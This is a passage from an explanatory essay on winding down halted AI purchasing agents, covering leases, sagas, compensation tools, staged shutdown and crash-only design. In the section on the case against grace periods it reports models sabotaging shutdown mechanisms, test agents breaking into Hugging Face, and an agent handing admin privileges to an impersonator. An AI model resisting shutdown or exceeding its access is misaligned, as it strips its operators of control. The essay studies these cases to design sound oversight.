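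When a provider suspends a model, the harness might still have records of the bookings and can send a standard cancellation without a model. It could do this when the model stops answering, if the furniture maker has decided in advance how long it should wait.

### The carrier and the builder after each halt

Suppose both companies have voted yes on 48-hour leases, which the agent renews every 12 hours. When the agent halts, each lease has at least 36 hours left, and the fair is 25 days away.

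After ten minutes, both leases are still in force. The agent should check the status of each task before sending anything, because it may have confirmed one booking just before it halted. A2A allows the receiver to use a message's identifier to detect a repeat, but doesn't require it.

After 15 hours, at least 21 hours remain. If the agent is back, it can renew the leases or confirm both bookings. Otherwise, an employee can do so by phone, but only if someone at the company knows that the bookings exist. The carrier and the builder could make sure of that by calling the furniture maker when the renewals stop, so an agent that asks for a reservation should give a person's name and number along with the dates.

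**After 18 days,** both leases have been expired for at least 16 days. If the reservations were free and the agent hadn't confirmed either booking, the furniture maker owes nothing, but it has a week to find a truck and a crew. A restarted agent should treat the old votes as void and ask the carrier and builder again. If it sent the pending confirmations instead, the builder might still be free and accept after the carrier had sold its space.

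Without leases, the outcome would depend on how long each company was willing to wait. Both might still be waiting on day 18 and have turned away other work, or one might have given up on day 3 without telling the other.

The worst case is a halt between the two confirmations, when the agent has confirmed the carrier and logged its decision but hasn't yet confirmed the builder. If the halt lasts ten minutes or 15 hours, the agent can read its log and send the missing confirmation while the builder's lease is still valid. After 18 days, the builder has probably taken another job, and the furniture maker has a truck on the way to an empty floor. If the cancellation fee is half the price, cancelling the booking costs $900.

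The agent can reduce this risk by first confirming the company that would be harder to replace. A week before a trade fair, a truck is probably easier to find than a crew that can build a stand, so the agent should confirm the builder before the carrier. That order could be wrong if the builder charges a much larger cancellation fee than the carrier.

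## Undoing finished steps with compensating actions

If the builder has taken another job by the time the agent returns, the furniture maker has to cancel the truck. The carrier has already finished its part, so the cancellation is a compensating action, and the carrier may charge a fee for it. Two-phase commit is designed to avoid such cancellations by making the companies wait for one another. The alternative is to let each company finish its step immediately and prepare a way to undo it in case the task fails.

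### How a saga works

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called this arrangement a saga. They had in mind database jobs so long that other jobs would have had to wait for hours if the first one kept its locks. A saga splits the long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each a complete transaction, and pairs them with compensating actions C₁ to Cₙ. Either all the steps run, or some of them run and their compensations follow in reverse order:

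T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Three of the furniture maker's purchases could form a saga like this.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the hotel | C₁: cancel the booking | Nothing until day 11, then a $200 fee |
| T₂: put $2,000 in escrow for the design | C₂: stop the job, recover the deposit and pay for the work done | A bill for part of a design |
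| T₃: buy the ticket | None | A $640 ticket |

Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues make this a rule in their recovery planner, which can't compensate a step while anything that depends on it still exists or is pending. For example, if a builder is working from the design, the furniture maker should call off the builder before stopping the designer.

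Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system resumes from the last saved point and repeats the failed step until it succeeds. After most halts, the furniture maker would want forward recovery, since it still wants to go to the fair and only needs somebody to send the missing confirmations. Backward recovery makes sense if the company has decided not to go or if a necessary step has become impossible.

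*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of AI agents. In this version, if step Tⱼ fails, the compensations start from Cⱼ₋₁, because a failed step has nothing to undo. That is true if the airline refused the request, but not if it issued the ticket and its reply got lost. A halt may leave the last step in the same uncertain state, so its compensation has to be safe whether or not the step took effect.

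A saga also gives up isolation, the property that nobody else sees unfinished work. The builder might read the finished design and buy timber for it. If the furniture maker then cancels the project, the builder still has the timber, and the original saga scheme includes no warning for people who have acted on a step that is later reversed.

### Recording the compensation first

Suppose the harness books the hotel and then writes down how to cancel it. If the machine fails between the two steps, the company has a room and no record of it. If the harness writes the record first, the worst outcome is an instruction to cancel a room that it never booked. The hotel would reject that cancellation, and no harm would be done.

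The early record can't include a booking reference, because the hotel hasn't issued one yet. But it can include the hotel, the traveller, the dates, how to cancel and the last day to cancel for free. It should also include the idempotency key or trip number that the harness is about to send. If the hotel's reply never arrives, somebody can use the trip number to look for the booking.

The compensation also needs its own record. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures, and that it can time out like any other request. Cancelling the hotel twice is harmless, but repeating the designer's payment would mean paying twice for the same work.

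### Leaving the irreversible step until last

The furniture maker's agent asked for a non-refundable ticket while the carrier and the builder were still waiting for confirmation. If either booking had fallen through, the company would have had a ticket to a fair where it had no stand. The agent should have bought the ticket last, when no other step could fail and make it useless.

Waiting costs money if the fare is rising. Let *q* be the probability that one of the other steps fails, and *r* the amount by which the fare will rise in the meantime. Buying first wastes $640 with probability *q*, while buying last costs an extra *r* with probability 1 − *q*. Buying last is therefore cheaper on average if

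*q* > *r* / (640 + *r*).

For a $40 rise, that is about 6%. An agent that hasn't found a builder a few weeks before a trade fair probably faces a higher risk.

If a task has two irreversible steps, only one of them can be last. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that Atomix, their layer between agents and tools, can't make two such actions happen together unless the tools support it. Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it records which one went through. An agent should therefore take the first irreversible step only when it can repeat every remaining step until it succeeds. It can keep trying to email the itinerary to the traveller until the message goes through, but it may never find a builder, however often it tries.

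### Planning compensations in advance

SagaLLM pairs every operation in a plan with a compensation. It keeps a record of the bookings themselves and a log of each operation, including the model's reasons for it. A third record, the dependency graph, contains entries of the form

(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *c*ᵢⱼ),

which means that operation *o*ⱼ depends on operation *o*ᵢ under condition *c*ᵢⱼ. For example, building the stand depends on the design, on condition that the design arrives by day 5. When an operation fails, SagaLLM follows the graph to find what else is affected. If the truck falls through, the furniture maker might need to replan the delivery but could keep its hotel.

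After a halt, the log of reasons would tell a person or a backup model why the agent had bought the euros.

SagaLLM also has separate agents check the plan and its results, and each sees only a small part of the task. Chang and Geng's better support for this design is the studies they cite of models failing to correct their own mistakes. They also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which they take to mean that a model can't reliably check its own reasoning, but the theorems are about what formal systems can prove, so they are a weak basis for a claim about language models. Independent checking doesn't protect against a halt if the checking agents use the same provider as the agent they check.

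If a plan includes a specific cancellation for every booking, an ordinary program can send those cancellations while every model is off, an advantage of planning ahead that Chang and Geng don't discuss. The plan has to be stored where that program can read it, and somebody should check the cancellations before the agent starts booking.

### Holding actions back until the rest is settled

Atomix leaves less to undo by delaying some actions. In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. The group of actions goes through four stages.

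1. **Execute.** The agent makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
2. **Seal.** The program that runs the agent declares the group complete. Atomix rejects any later addition.
3. **Check.** Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive.
4. **Settle.** If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email. If the flight has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

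For the third stage, Atomix gives each group a number *e* that fixes its place in time. It keeps a marker *F*(*r*) for each resource *r*, such as a hotel booking, and moves the marker forward only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. The group can settle when *F*(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource it has read or changed.

This restores some of the isolation that a saga gives up. In one test, four agents worked on the same orders, and some tried to cancel an order while others changed its address. Locking each order only during a single call left about five conflicts per run, while Atomix left none in 100 runs. But Atomix can coordinate only the agents that work through it, and the hotel still sees each reservation as soon as the agent makes it.

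A halt before the fourth stage leaves the email unsent. If Atomix had treated the furniture maker's ticket the same way, the airline would never have received the request, and there would be no $640 purchase to investigate. But the agent wouldn't have had a seat until Atomix released the request, and somebody would still have to cancel the reservations.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well Atomix copes with failing tools. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, they gave each tool call a 30% chance of going wrong, a rate chosen to stress the system rather than to estimate how often real tools fail. Atomix finished 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other debris, while six alternatives finished between 0% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the work again, finished 53%, so the test doesn't show a clear difference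 between the two. They were also close on web-browsing tasks, at 57% and 53%, and on desktop tasks, at 37% each. A method that combined locks, a log and rollback came fairly close to both, with 48% on the web-browsing tasks and 32% on the desktop tasks.

Some of the gap on τ-bench probably comes from retrying failed calls rather than from delaying effects. Atomix and checkpoint replay both rerun failed work, while the simplest alternative just passes the error to the agent. In a simpler simulation, four of the five alternatives did about as well as Atomix on every kind of fault except duplicate delivery.

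The evidence for holding back irreversible actions is much stronger. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A saga-style method sent 400, since no compensation can recall an email, and checkpoint replay sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code specific to the email tool. Atomix's result depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 when the researchers deliberately misclassified the email.

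### Rolling back from a log of tool calls

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), takes the simplest approach of the three. RAC sits between an existing agent and its tools and logs each call as pending before it runs. It needs no plan or delay. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC works back through the log and compensates everything.

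To do so, RAC needs instructions that pair "book flight" with "cancel flight" and identify which booking reference to use. A developer can put these in the agent's settings or the tool's description. Otherwise RAC gets them from a model, as it did in most of the published tests.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with recovery methods that rely on a model's planning, mainly SagaLLM. They claim that on complex problems RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both running time and use of tokens, the units of text that models process. They couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to work and got no reply from its authors, so they tested a version they repaired themselves.

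The savings also vary widely. On one planning problem, RAC used 10,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 250,000. On simulated telecom support tasks, RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM (176,000 against 100,000) and took nearly twice as long. But it completed 99% of those tasks, while SagaLLM usually handed the customer over to a person.

In the test most like the trade fair, an agent has to book flights for three people. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to compare the methods, but the failures show that keeping a log doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

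When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects, which is risky. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" and shouldn't cause an error every time an agent uses it. But buying a non-refundable ticket has no compensation either. RAC would skip the $640 purchase as though it were a price search, and the furniture maker might believe the rollback was complete.

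They leave other solutions to future work and suggest asking the user or a model. A list of tools that only read information would cover many of the harmless cases. RAC could then flag any other tool without a compensating action for a person to review. Atomix already does roughly this by marking an effect as unresolved if it has no way to reverse it.

A halt exposes two further gaps in RAC. Its rollback works from completed calls, so it might skip the ticket request, which would still be marked as pending. RAC also doesn't look for each compensating action until the rollback begins. If it relies on a model to find these actions and the provider has suspended that model, RAC can't work out how to cancel the purchases listed in the log.

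### Tests that break a tool but leave the agent running

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery separately from general ability. It ran simulated business tasks in pairs, one normal and one with a fault, and counted how often agents that completed the normal version also recovered from the fault. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs. When an action worked but its reply was lost, they recovered in 46.72% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. The newer commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better. They succeeded in 79% of normal runs and, with plain retries, recovered in 21% of cases.

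When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise idempotency keys, the two commercial models recovered from lost replies in 97% of cases.

Recovery was harder in four tasks where the fault struck after a tool had made part of a change. Plain retries, keys and a local log all recovered in 0% of cases. Checking the current state before retrying recovered in 26%. All of those successes came from one task, where the check showed that a new cloud service was already running and the agent could continue from there. In another task, an abandoned lock file blocked every retry, and the method had no step for removing it. A check after a halt may show that the furniture maker has a room and half a design, but somebody still needs a way to deal with them.

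UndoBench tests hardly any undoing. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because their tools had no compensating actions. The one method built around undoing also had none, so it fell back on retries and recovered about as often as plain retrying. This is typical of research on agents. In their survey, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in how agents manage stored information.

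None of the main tests stops the whole agent. Mohammadi and colleagues, Perera and colleagues, and Sah and colleagues all make individual tool calls fail, while Chang and Geng's scenarios change a plan's circumstances, for example with a traffic alert. The harness keeps running in each test, so it can detect the problem and begin the recovery, but a real halt may leave nothing running to do this. Sah and colleagues list two untested faults that a halt could easily cause: a crash after a reply arrives but before the agent saves it, and a fault during a compensation.

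Mohammadi and colleagues came closest to testing a halt in a small set of tests where they killed the Atomix program itself, 50 times at each of four points. The current prototype keeps its record of completed actions in a database on disk, and it never repeated an action after a restart. But in the 100 trials where the program was killed before acting, the action never happened. An agent buying a ticket might therefore be left without one after a restart, though it wouldn't buy two. The tests cover a single program on a single machine, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim the same protection for a system spread over several machines.

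The published success rates are therefore evidence about agents with unreliable tools. They are little help in estimating how much a halted agent would leave behind, because recovery after a halt has to wait for a restart or for another program to take over.

### Where the compensator has to run

The compensator (the program that sends the compensations) and the log can help during a halt only if the halt hasn't stopped them too. How to keep them running depends on who stopped the agent.

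| What has stopped | What the compensator needs |
|---|---|
| One model | A list of compensations that it can carry out without a model |
| The whole account with the provider | The same list, with the log and logins stored outside that account |
| The machine or cloud host | Another machine, preferably at another company |
| Access to one merchant | A person who can phone or write to the merchant |
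| Payments | Permission to receive refunds and to pay what is still owed |

RAC could meet several of these conditions. Perera and colleagues describe running its recovery manager as a separate service and keeping the log in an external database. They suggest this for agents whose software lacks suitable connection points, but it would also protect the log from a crash. The compensator would still need another signal to start recovery, such as a break in regular messages from the harness, because RAC starts recovering when a tool or the agent's framework reports an error, and a harness that has lost power can't report one. As with an exchange's cancel timer, the harness should send these messages only if the model has replied recently.

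The compensator also needs its own login, so that it can still cancel the room if the furniture maker revokes the agent's login. If the compensator's login could cancel bookings but not make them, someone who misused it would be able to do less damage.

The decision to roll back should lie outside the agent too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways a company's control system can intervene in an agent's work, along with pausing it and referring a decision to a person. Tallam has built and tested the core of the program that makes such decisions, but not the full system with a working agent.

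An automatic rollback would be a mistake in most halts. After ten minutes of silence, it would cancel a hotel and a design for a fair that the company still wants to attend. A better compensator would first tell a named employee which commitments are open and when each becomes more expensive to cancel. It would then act on its own only where the company had given instructions in advance.

The agent might also resume in the middle of a rollback, see that the hotel booking is gone, and make a new one while the compensator is still cancelling the rest. To prevent this, the compensator should mark the task as under cancellation in the shared log before it does anything else, and the harness should check for that mark before every purchase. A request the agent sent before the halt could still arrive late, so the compensator has to check again for new bookings after it finishes.

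### When a payment block stops refunds

A bank that blocks an agent's payments may also block the payments needed to undo its purchases. Some compensations need no payment from the buyer. The hotel can release the $1,200 hold no matter what has happened to the furniture maker's bank account. A refund to a blocked card often goes through too, because the block usually stops new charges but not refunds. But if the bank has frozen the whole account, or a stablecoin issuer has blocked the company's address, the refund may fail or the company may be unable to use the money.

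Other compensations require the buyer to pay. If the furniture maker stops the design early, it recovers its $2,000 from escrow but owes the designer for the work done so far. Cancelling the hotel late costs $200. A broker that has blocked the account may also refuse to sell the euro contracts.

The block may also be on the seller's side. If a payment processor suspends a hotel's account, the hotel may agree to a refund but be unable to send it. A seller whose agent handles refunds would have the same problem if that agent were halted. The buyer might then get its money back sooner through a card dispute than by waiting for the seller.

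A bank could reduce the problem by blocking new purchases while letting through refunds that refer to an earlier payment and don't exceed it. Payments that a buyer owes after cancelling are harder to exempt because they look much like new purchases to a bank, so a person would probably have to approve them. The furniture maker shouldn't wait for that approval before it cancels. It can tell the designer to stop today, then pay the bill when the account works again.

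The compensator should also carry on if one refund fails. RAC's published rollback procedure returns an error as soon as a compensation fails. It would work backwards through the furniture maker's purchases and reach the design before the hotel, so a blocked escrow refund for the design could leave the room booked. It would be safer to mark the design as unresolved and go on to the hotel, which doesn't depend on it.

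The marking has to be accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 600 trials in which compensations had a 30% chance of failing, and Atomix correctly identified every transaction that still had something to clean up. With that feature off, it wrongly reported 36 of them as clean.

### What it costs to undo the trade fair

Suppose the agent made all three purchases on day 0, the airline did issue the ticket, and the company decides at the end of day 2 not to go to the fair. The designer charges $400 a day for five days and has finished two of them. If the company can cancel at once, it loses $640 on the flight, nothing on the hotel and $800 on the design, or $1,440 in all. The table shows what happens if the agent halts just before it sends the cancellations and nobody else sends them until it returns.

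| Delay | Flight | Hotel | Design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $640 | $0 | $800 | $1,440 |
| Ten minutes | $640 | $0 | $800 | $1,440 |
| 15 hours | $640 | $0 | $800 to $1,200 | $1,440 to $1,840 |
| 18 days | $640 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,840 |

A delay of 15 hours costs at most one more day of design work, and perhaps nothing if most of it falls at night. By day 20, the designer has finished the job and the hotel's free cancellation period ended nine days earlier, so undoing the task costs almost twice as much. The loss on the flight stays the same because the whole fare was lost on the first day. The company might have avoided that loss by cancelling within 24 hours, if the US rule on free cancellation covered the ticket.

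The totals exclude any gain or loss on the euro contracts, which has a standard deviation of about $990 over 18 days. They also exclude the $900 cancellation fee, which would apply if the agent had confirmed the carrier.

Reverse order isn't the cheapest here. The hotel and the design don't depend on each other, and cancelling the design costs $400 more each day, while cancelling the hotel is free until day 11. An employee with time for only one phone call on day 2 should call the designer. On day 11, with the design already delivered, they should call the hotel first.

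The furniture maker could limit the cost of a long delay by agreeing with the designer to pause after two days unless somebody approves the first sketches. Undoing the task on day 20 would then cost $1,640 instead of $2,840. But if the company still wanted to go to the fair, the pause would leave it with an unfinished design and five days to build a stand. The request for approval should therefore go to an employee as well as to the agent.

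## Stopping in stages instead of at once

A compensator deals with commitments that a halt has already orphaned. If there are a few minutes between the decision to stop an agent and the halt itself, a staged stop can use them to leave fewer commitments orphaned. It first blocks new commitments, then closes or hands over the open ones, and finally shuts down the agent.

### How servers shut down

Operators have stopped server programs in stages for decades. On a Unix system, an operator normally asks a program to end by sending it the SIGTERM signal. The program can catch the signal and run shutdown code, for example to finish the current request and save its files. If it doesn't end, the operator can send SIGKILL, which no program can catch or ignore. The operating system then ends the program immediately, even in the middle of a step.

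Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. According to its documentation, it combines the two signals with a deadline when it stops a pod, its basic unit of running software.

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a countdown, which is 30 seconds by default.
2. It runs a preparation script if the pod's owner has supplied one.
3. It sends SIGTERM to the main program in each container.
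4. Meanwhile, it takes the pod off the list of places that receive new requests.
5. When the countdown ends, it sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running.

The preparation script uses part of the 30 seconds. Removing the pod from the list takes a moment, so a few new requests can still reach a program that is already shutting down. Similarly, if a ban on new purchases takes a minute to reach the payment service, a purchasing agent may buy something after the harness has listed the agent's open commitments. The harness should wait until the ban is in force before listing the commitments.

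Thirty seconds suits a web server that answers most requests within a second. An agent's model can take more than a minute on one difficult step, and in Li's tests of unanswered requests, a service could take 90 seconds to act. But a longer countdown wouldn't be enough, because Kubernetes only checks whether the program has ended. An agent that exits cleanly after two seconds passes that check even if it has left a hotel room and a currency position with nobody in charge of them.

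### Machines, chemical plants and a parked train

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Each has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Revoke every login and end the program |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under power, then the power goes off | Wind down the open commitments, then revoke the logins |
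| 2 | The machine comes to rest and the power stays on | Pause the agent and leave its logins valid |

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 exists because some machines need power to stop safely. If a heavy blade has an electric brake, cutting the power leaves the blade spinning. Similarly, an agent needs its logins to cancel what it has booked.

Chemical plants need a more elaborate sequence. Perez explains that a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Engineers design the order of shutdown in advance. Trained operators follow written procedures, and an automatic system closes valves as a backup when a measurement crosses a threshold. Plants are also commonly designed to move towards a safe state if they lose power or signal. Even when a US federal court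 halts a dangerous workplace operation, the law lets the employer stop it in "a safe and orderly manner".

A stop can also fail after it seems complete. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their air pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with new rules for securing stopped trains.

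A furniture purchase has far lower stakes, but turning off the harness while it is still renewing the leases on the truck and the crew would release both in much the same way.

### A procedure for agents

These practices suggest the following order of steps for a purchasing agent. The harness or a separate program should carry them out, because the model itself may be about to stop running.

1. **Forbid new commitments.** Withdraw the right to buy, book and trade, and stop scheduled jobs and helper agents from starting new work.
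2. **List what is open.** Start from the durable log, then compare it with the card account, the exchange and the other companies' records. Enter any in-flight request as unknown.
3. **Finish what is nearly complete,** if stopping halfway would be worse than either finishing or never having started.
4. **Cancel what is cheap to cancel,** counting the cost of getting it back.
5. **Keep refunds and cancellations working** until the end.
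6. **Hand the rest to a named person,** with the deadlines, and wait for that person to confirm.
7. **Revoke the remaining credentials** and end the program.

The furniture maker therefore revokes the agent's credentials in two stages, starting with the right to spend and ending with the right to cancel. This requires separate logins or a login with adjustable permissions. With a single all-purpose password, the furniture maker has to either leave the agent able to buy or stop it from cancelling.

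Step 3 could easily become an excuse to carry on, but the exception can be narrow, as it was in the US order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The order took effect immediately and no new flight could begin, but according to Perez, aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". The equivalent for an agent is sending the second of two linked confirmations when the first has already gone out.

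An email from the harness doesn't complete the handover in step 6, because the commitments are still orphaned if the named person is on a plane and can't respond. The program should then try a second person. If nobody answers, it should leave the log and the right to cancel with the compensator.

### The trade fair with 15 minutes' notice

Suppose the furniture maker learns at 4:00 pm on a weekday that its model will be switched off at 4:15. All five items are still open, and neither the carrier nor the builder has received its confirmation.

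The harness first tells the payment service and the broker to refuse new purchases from the agent, then makes its list. It checks the airline for a booking but doesn't resend the request for the $640 ticket, even with the original key, because the repeat would buy a ticket if the first request was lost. It lists the flight's status as unknown and attaches the key.

Next, it cancels the resting order for two more euro contracts, which costs nothing, and waits for the exchange to confirm that the order hadn't already filled. It keeps the hotel booking. Cancelling would also be free, but during a trade fair the company might not find another room at that price.

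The carrier and the builder can wait too. Their leases have at least 36 hours left, so an employee can send both confirmations in the morning. If the agent had already confirmed the builder, the harness should send the carrier's confirmation now, provided the company had approved the booking.

At 4:10 the harness calls an employee, who opens the list and accepts it. The last logins are disabled at 4:14. The table compares the position on day 18 with the position after an abrupt halt that nobody noticed.

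| Item | Abrupt halt | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Nobody has asked the airline, and a second purchase could waste $640 | The employee called the airline on day 1 |
| Hotel | The room is still booked, and cancelling now costs $200 | The room is still booked, and the employee reviewed it before day 11 |
| Design | The escrow deadline passed on day 10 with nobody checking the design | The employee checked the design, if the escrow accepts a decision from anyone but the agent |
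| Currency | A 31% chance that the resting order filled and left the account short of margin | Four contracts, with an employee watching the margin |
| Carrier and builder | Both leases lapsed on day 2 | Both bookings are confirmed |

A last-minute procedure that lasts 15 minutes can't change an escrow contract that names the agent's address as the only judge of the work. The furniture maker needed to give an employee a key earlier, when the agent paid the deposit.

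If the company decides to skip the fair, an employee with the list can start cancelling at once. In the earlier example, where the company gave up at the end of day 2, cancelling immediately would cost $1,440, compared with $2,840 after an 18-day delay.

A full wind-down makes little sense for a ten-minute halt, since it could take longer than the outage. The harness should pause first, as in a category 2 stop, and begin winding down if the model is still unavailable after about an hour. If the provider has announced a suspension with no end date, the harness should start winding down immediately. After 15 hours, the two approaches leave much the same commitments open. The main difference is that after a wind-down somebody knows about them, which matters most if the halt has also made the transcript inaccessible.

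### Checkpoints and durable execution

A halted agent may be restarted later, so stopping it well is not enough. Many harnesses save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state from which it can restart. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but doesn't change outside records, such as a hotel's bookings. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 2:00, the agent books a room at 2:20 and the machine fails at 2:30. The restored agent has no record of the room and books another.

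Durable execution closes most of this gap by logging the result of each step. After a crash, the system reruns the program from the beginning but uses the logged result of each completed step instead of repeating the action. A model's output might differ the second time, so it must be logged too.

A small gap remains if the machine fails after the hotel accepts the booking but before the log records it, because the restarted program will book again. Temporal, which makes a widely used durable-execution system, advises developers to make such steps safe to repeat. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can repeat more than one step. After an agent pauses to ask a person a question, LangGraph resumes by restarting the current block of the program from its first line. An agent that made a purchase earlier in that block will make it again unless the developer has guarded against this.

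A complete log can cause a different mistake by leading the agent to rely on outdated approvals and prices. Suppose an employee approved $900 for extra lighting on the stand just before the halt. When the agent resumes on day 18, the system supplies the logged "yes" and the agent places the order, although the company may have cut the budget in the meantime. The carrier's logged price of $1,800 may also be out of date.

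Permissions with an expiry time are safer. If the agent resumes after a long halt, a one-hour payment mandate or a 24-hour token will have lapsed, so the purchase fails and the agent has to ask for permission again. The harness could also store an expiry time with each price and approval. After a long halt, it should check every open commitment and ask a person whether the company still wants the task done before the agent spends anything. Similarly, the US regulator's order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for its return to service, and each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

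### An experiment on recovery

How well an agent recovers depends partly on the information its tools can provide. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested this by changing only the interface between the agent and its tools, while keeping the task, fault and model the same. The tests ran Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six simulated workloads and produced 2,385 rows of results.

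Wang starts from a definition. Let *h* and *h*′ be two possible histories, Γ what the interface shows the agent, and *A* the set of next actions that would be safe. The agent is stuck when

Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h*′) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h*′) = ∅.

The two histories look identical, and no action is safe in both. A better model can infer which one occurred more accurately, but not with certainty. The interface can help by showing which history occurred, or by making one action safe in either case, as an idempotency key does for a retry.

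| What the interface added | Fault | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A way to resume an interrupted call | Temporary interruption | 100 more recoveries |
| Execution state stored outside the program | The program lost its memory | 100 more recoveries |
| Protection against repeated effects | The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 57 fewer duplicates |
| Stronger safeguards on changes | Data or permissions had changed | 50 fewer unsafe actions |
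| A check of the final result | The tool reported the wrong outcome | 28 fewer false reports |

The first two rows show different problems that are easy to confuse. If only the connection drops, the agent needs a way to return to the call it already made. If the program loses its memory, the agent also needs a record stored elsewhere. Suspending a model is mostly like losing the connection, while a machine crash causes the program to lose its memory.

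The two scores of 100 mean that every run recovered with the feature and none did without it. The test was built so that recovery required the feature, so the scores aren't an estimate of how often real agents would recover, though they do show that a good model can't make up for a missing record.

The fourth row is closest to the furniture maker's return on day 18. A safeguard might reject a purchase if the price had changed or the permission had ended, and Wang counted a safe refusal as correct. The benefit of checking the final result was 48 points for DeepSeek, 35 for Qwen, and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success.

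Most of the services were simulations. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones produced none. The result supports the mechanism, but it comes from a single database, which is very different from an airline's booking system.

### The case against giving an agent time

A grace period is a bad idea if the agent itself is the problem. An agent that is draining an account can drain more of it during a 15-minute grace period. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a grace period would have given them time to continue the break-in.

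Telling the agent that a stop is coming adds the risk that it will resist. Perez cites contrived experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. A harness can avoid even this smaller risk by withdrawing the right to spend before the model learns of the stop.

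A rough calculation shows when a grace period is worth having. Suppose the agent has $10,000 left in its budget, and a misbehaving agent would spend all of it during the grace period. Suppose also that stopping a well-behaved agent abruptly costs $1,400. If *m* is the probability that the agent is misbehaving, a grace period has the lower expected cost only if

10,000*m* < 1,400(1 − *m*),

which means that *m* must be below about 12%. An overloaded provider or a government order against a model is hardly evidence that this particular agent has done anything wrong, so a grace period is reasonable. After a fraud alert, *m* could easily be above 12%, and the furniture maker should cut everything off.

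Blocking purchases first removes most of the $10,000 from the calculation. A misbehaving agent could still cancel good bookings, mislead the builder or delete records, so the log needs to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

The stop command needs protection too. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. If the furniture maker's staged stop worked for anyone who asked, a rival exhibitor might be able to trigger it.

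### Designing every stop as a crash

George Candea and Armando Fox argued more generally against careful shutdowns in *Crash-Only Software* (2003). Every system will crash sometimes, so its designers have to write recovery code anyway, and a clean shutdown procedure is extra code to build and test. Candea and Fox proposed that programs stop only by crashing and start only by running recovery. They also found that a clean shutdown could be slower. Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart after one, and 48 seconds after a crash.

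Their design rules include precautions already described, such as storing important data where it survives a crash, marking which requests are safe to repeat, and leasing resources. An agent that follows these rules is ready to stop at any moment. The harness saves each idempotency key before using it, the exchange order expires at the end of the day, the truck and the crew are on leases, and an employee has a calendar reminder for the hotel. If the machine then loses power, most of the work of a staged stop has already been done. This is a strong argument because the worst halts give no notice, and a company that relies on a staged stop will discover the gaps in its precautions only when it can't run one.

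But Candea and Fox were writing about systems whose parts one designer can control. The furniture maker can't put a non-refundable ticket on a lease or make a hotel drop a booking. Recovery code also can't decide whether the company still wants the ticket or the room, so someone has to. The furniture maker should therefore design for a crash and, when there is time, use a staged stop for whatever the design couldn't cover.

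### A fixed program that can only cancel

One way to address the worry about misbehaving agents is to keep the agent out of the wind-down. The harness stops the model at once, and a fixed program like the compensator, which can cancel but not buy, carries out the wind-down. The trade-fair task shows how much of it such a program could handle.

| Item | What a cancel-only program can do | What it leaves to a person |
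|---|---|---|
| Flight | Look for a booking | Deciding whether to buy again |
| Hotel | Cancel the room | Deciding whether the company still wants it |
| Design | Tell the designer to stop | Judging the design and paying for work done |
| Currency | Cancel the resting order | Adding margin or selling the contracts |
| Carrier and builder | Release the truck and the crew | Confirming both bookings |

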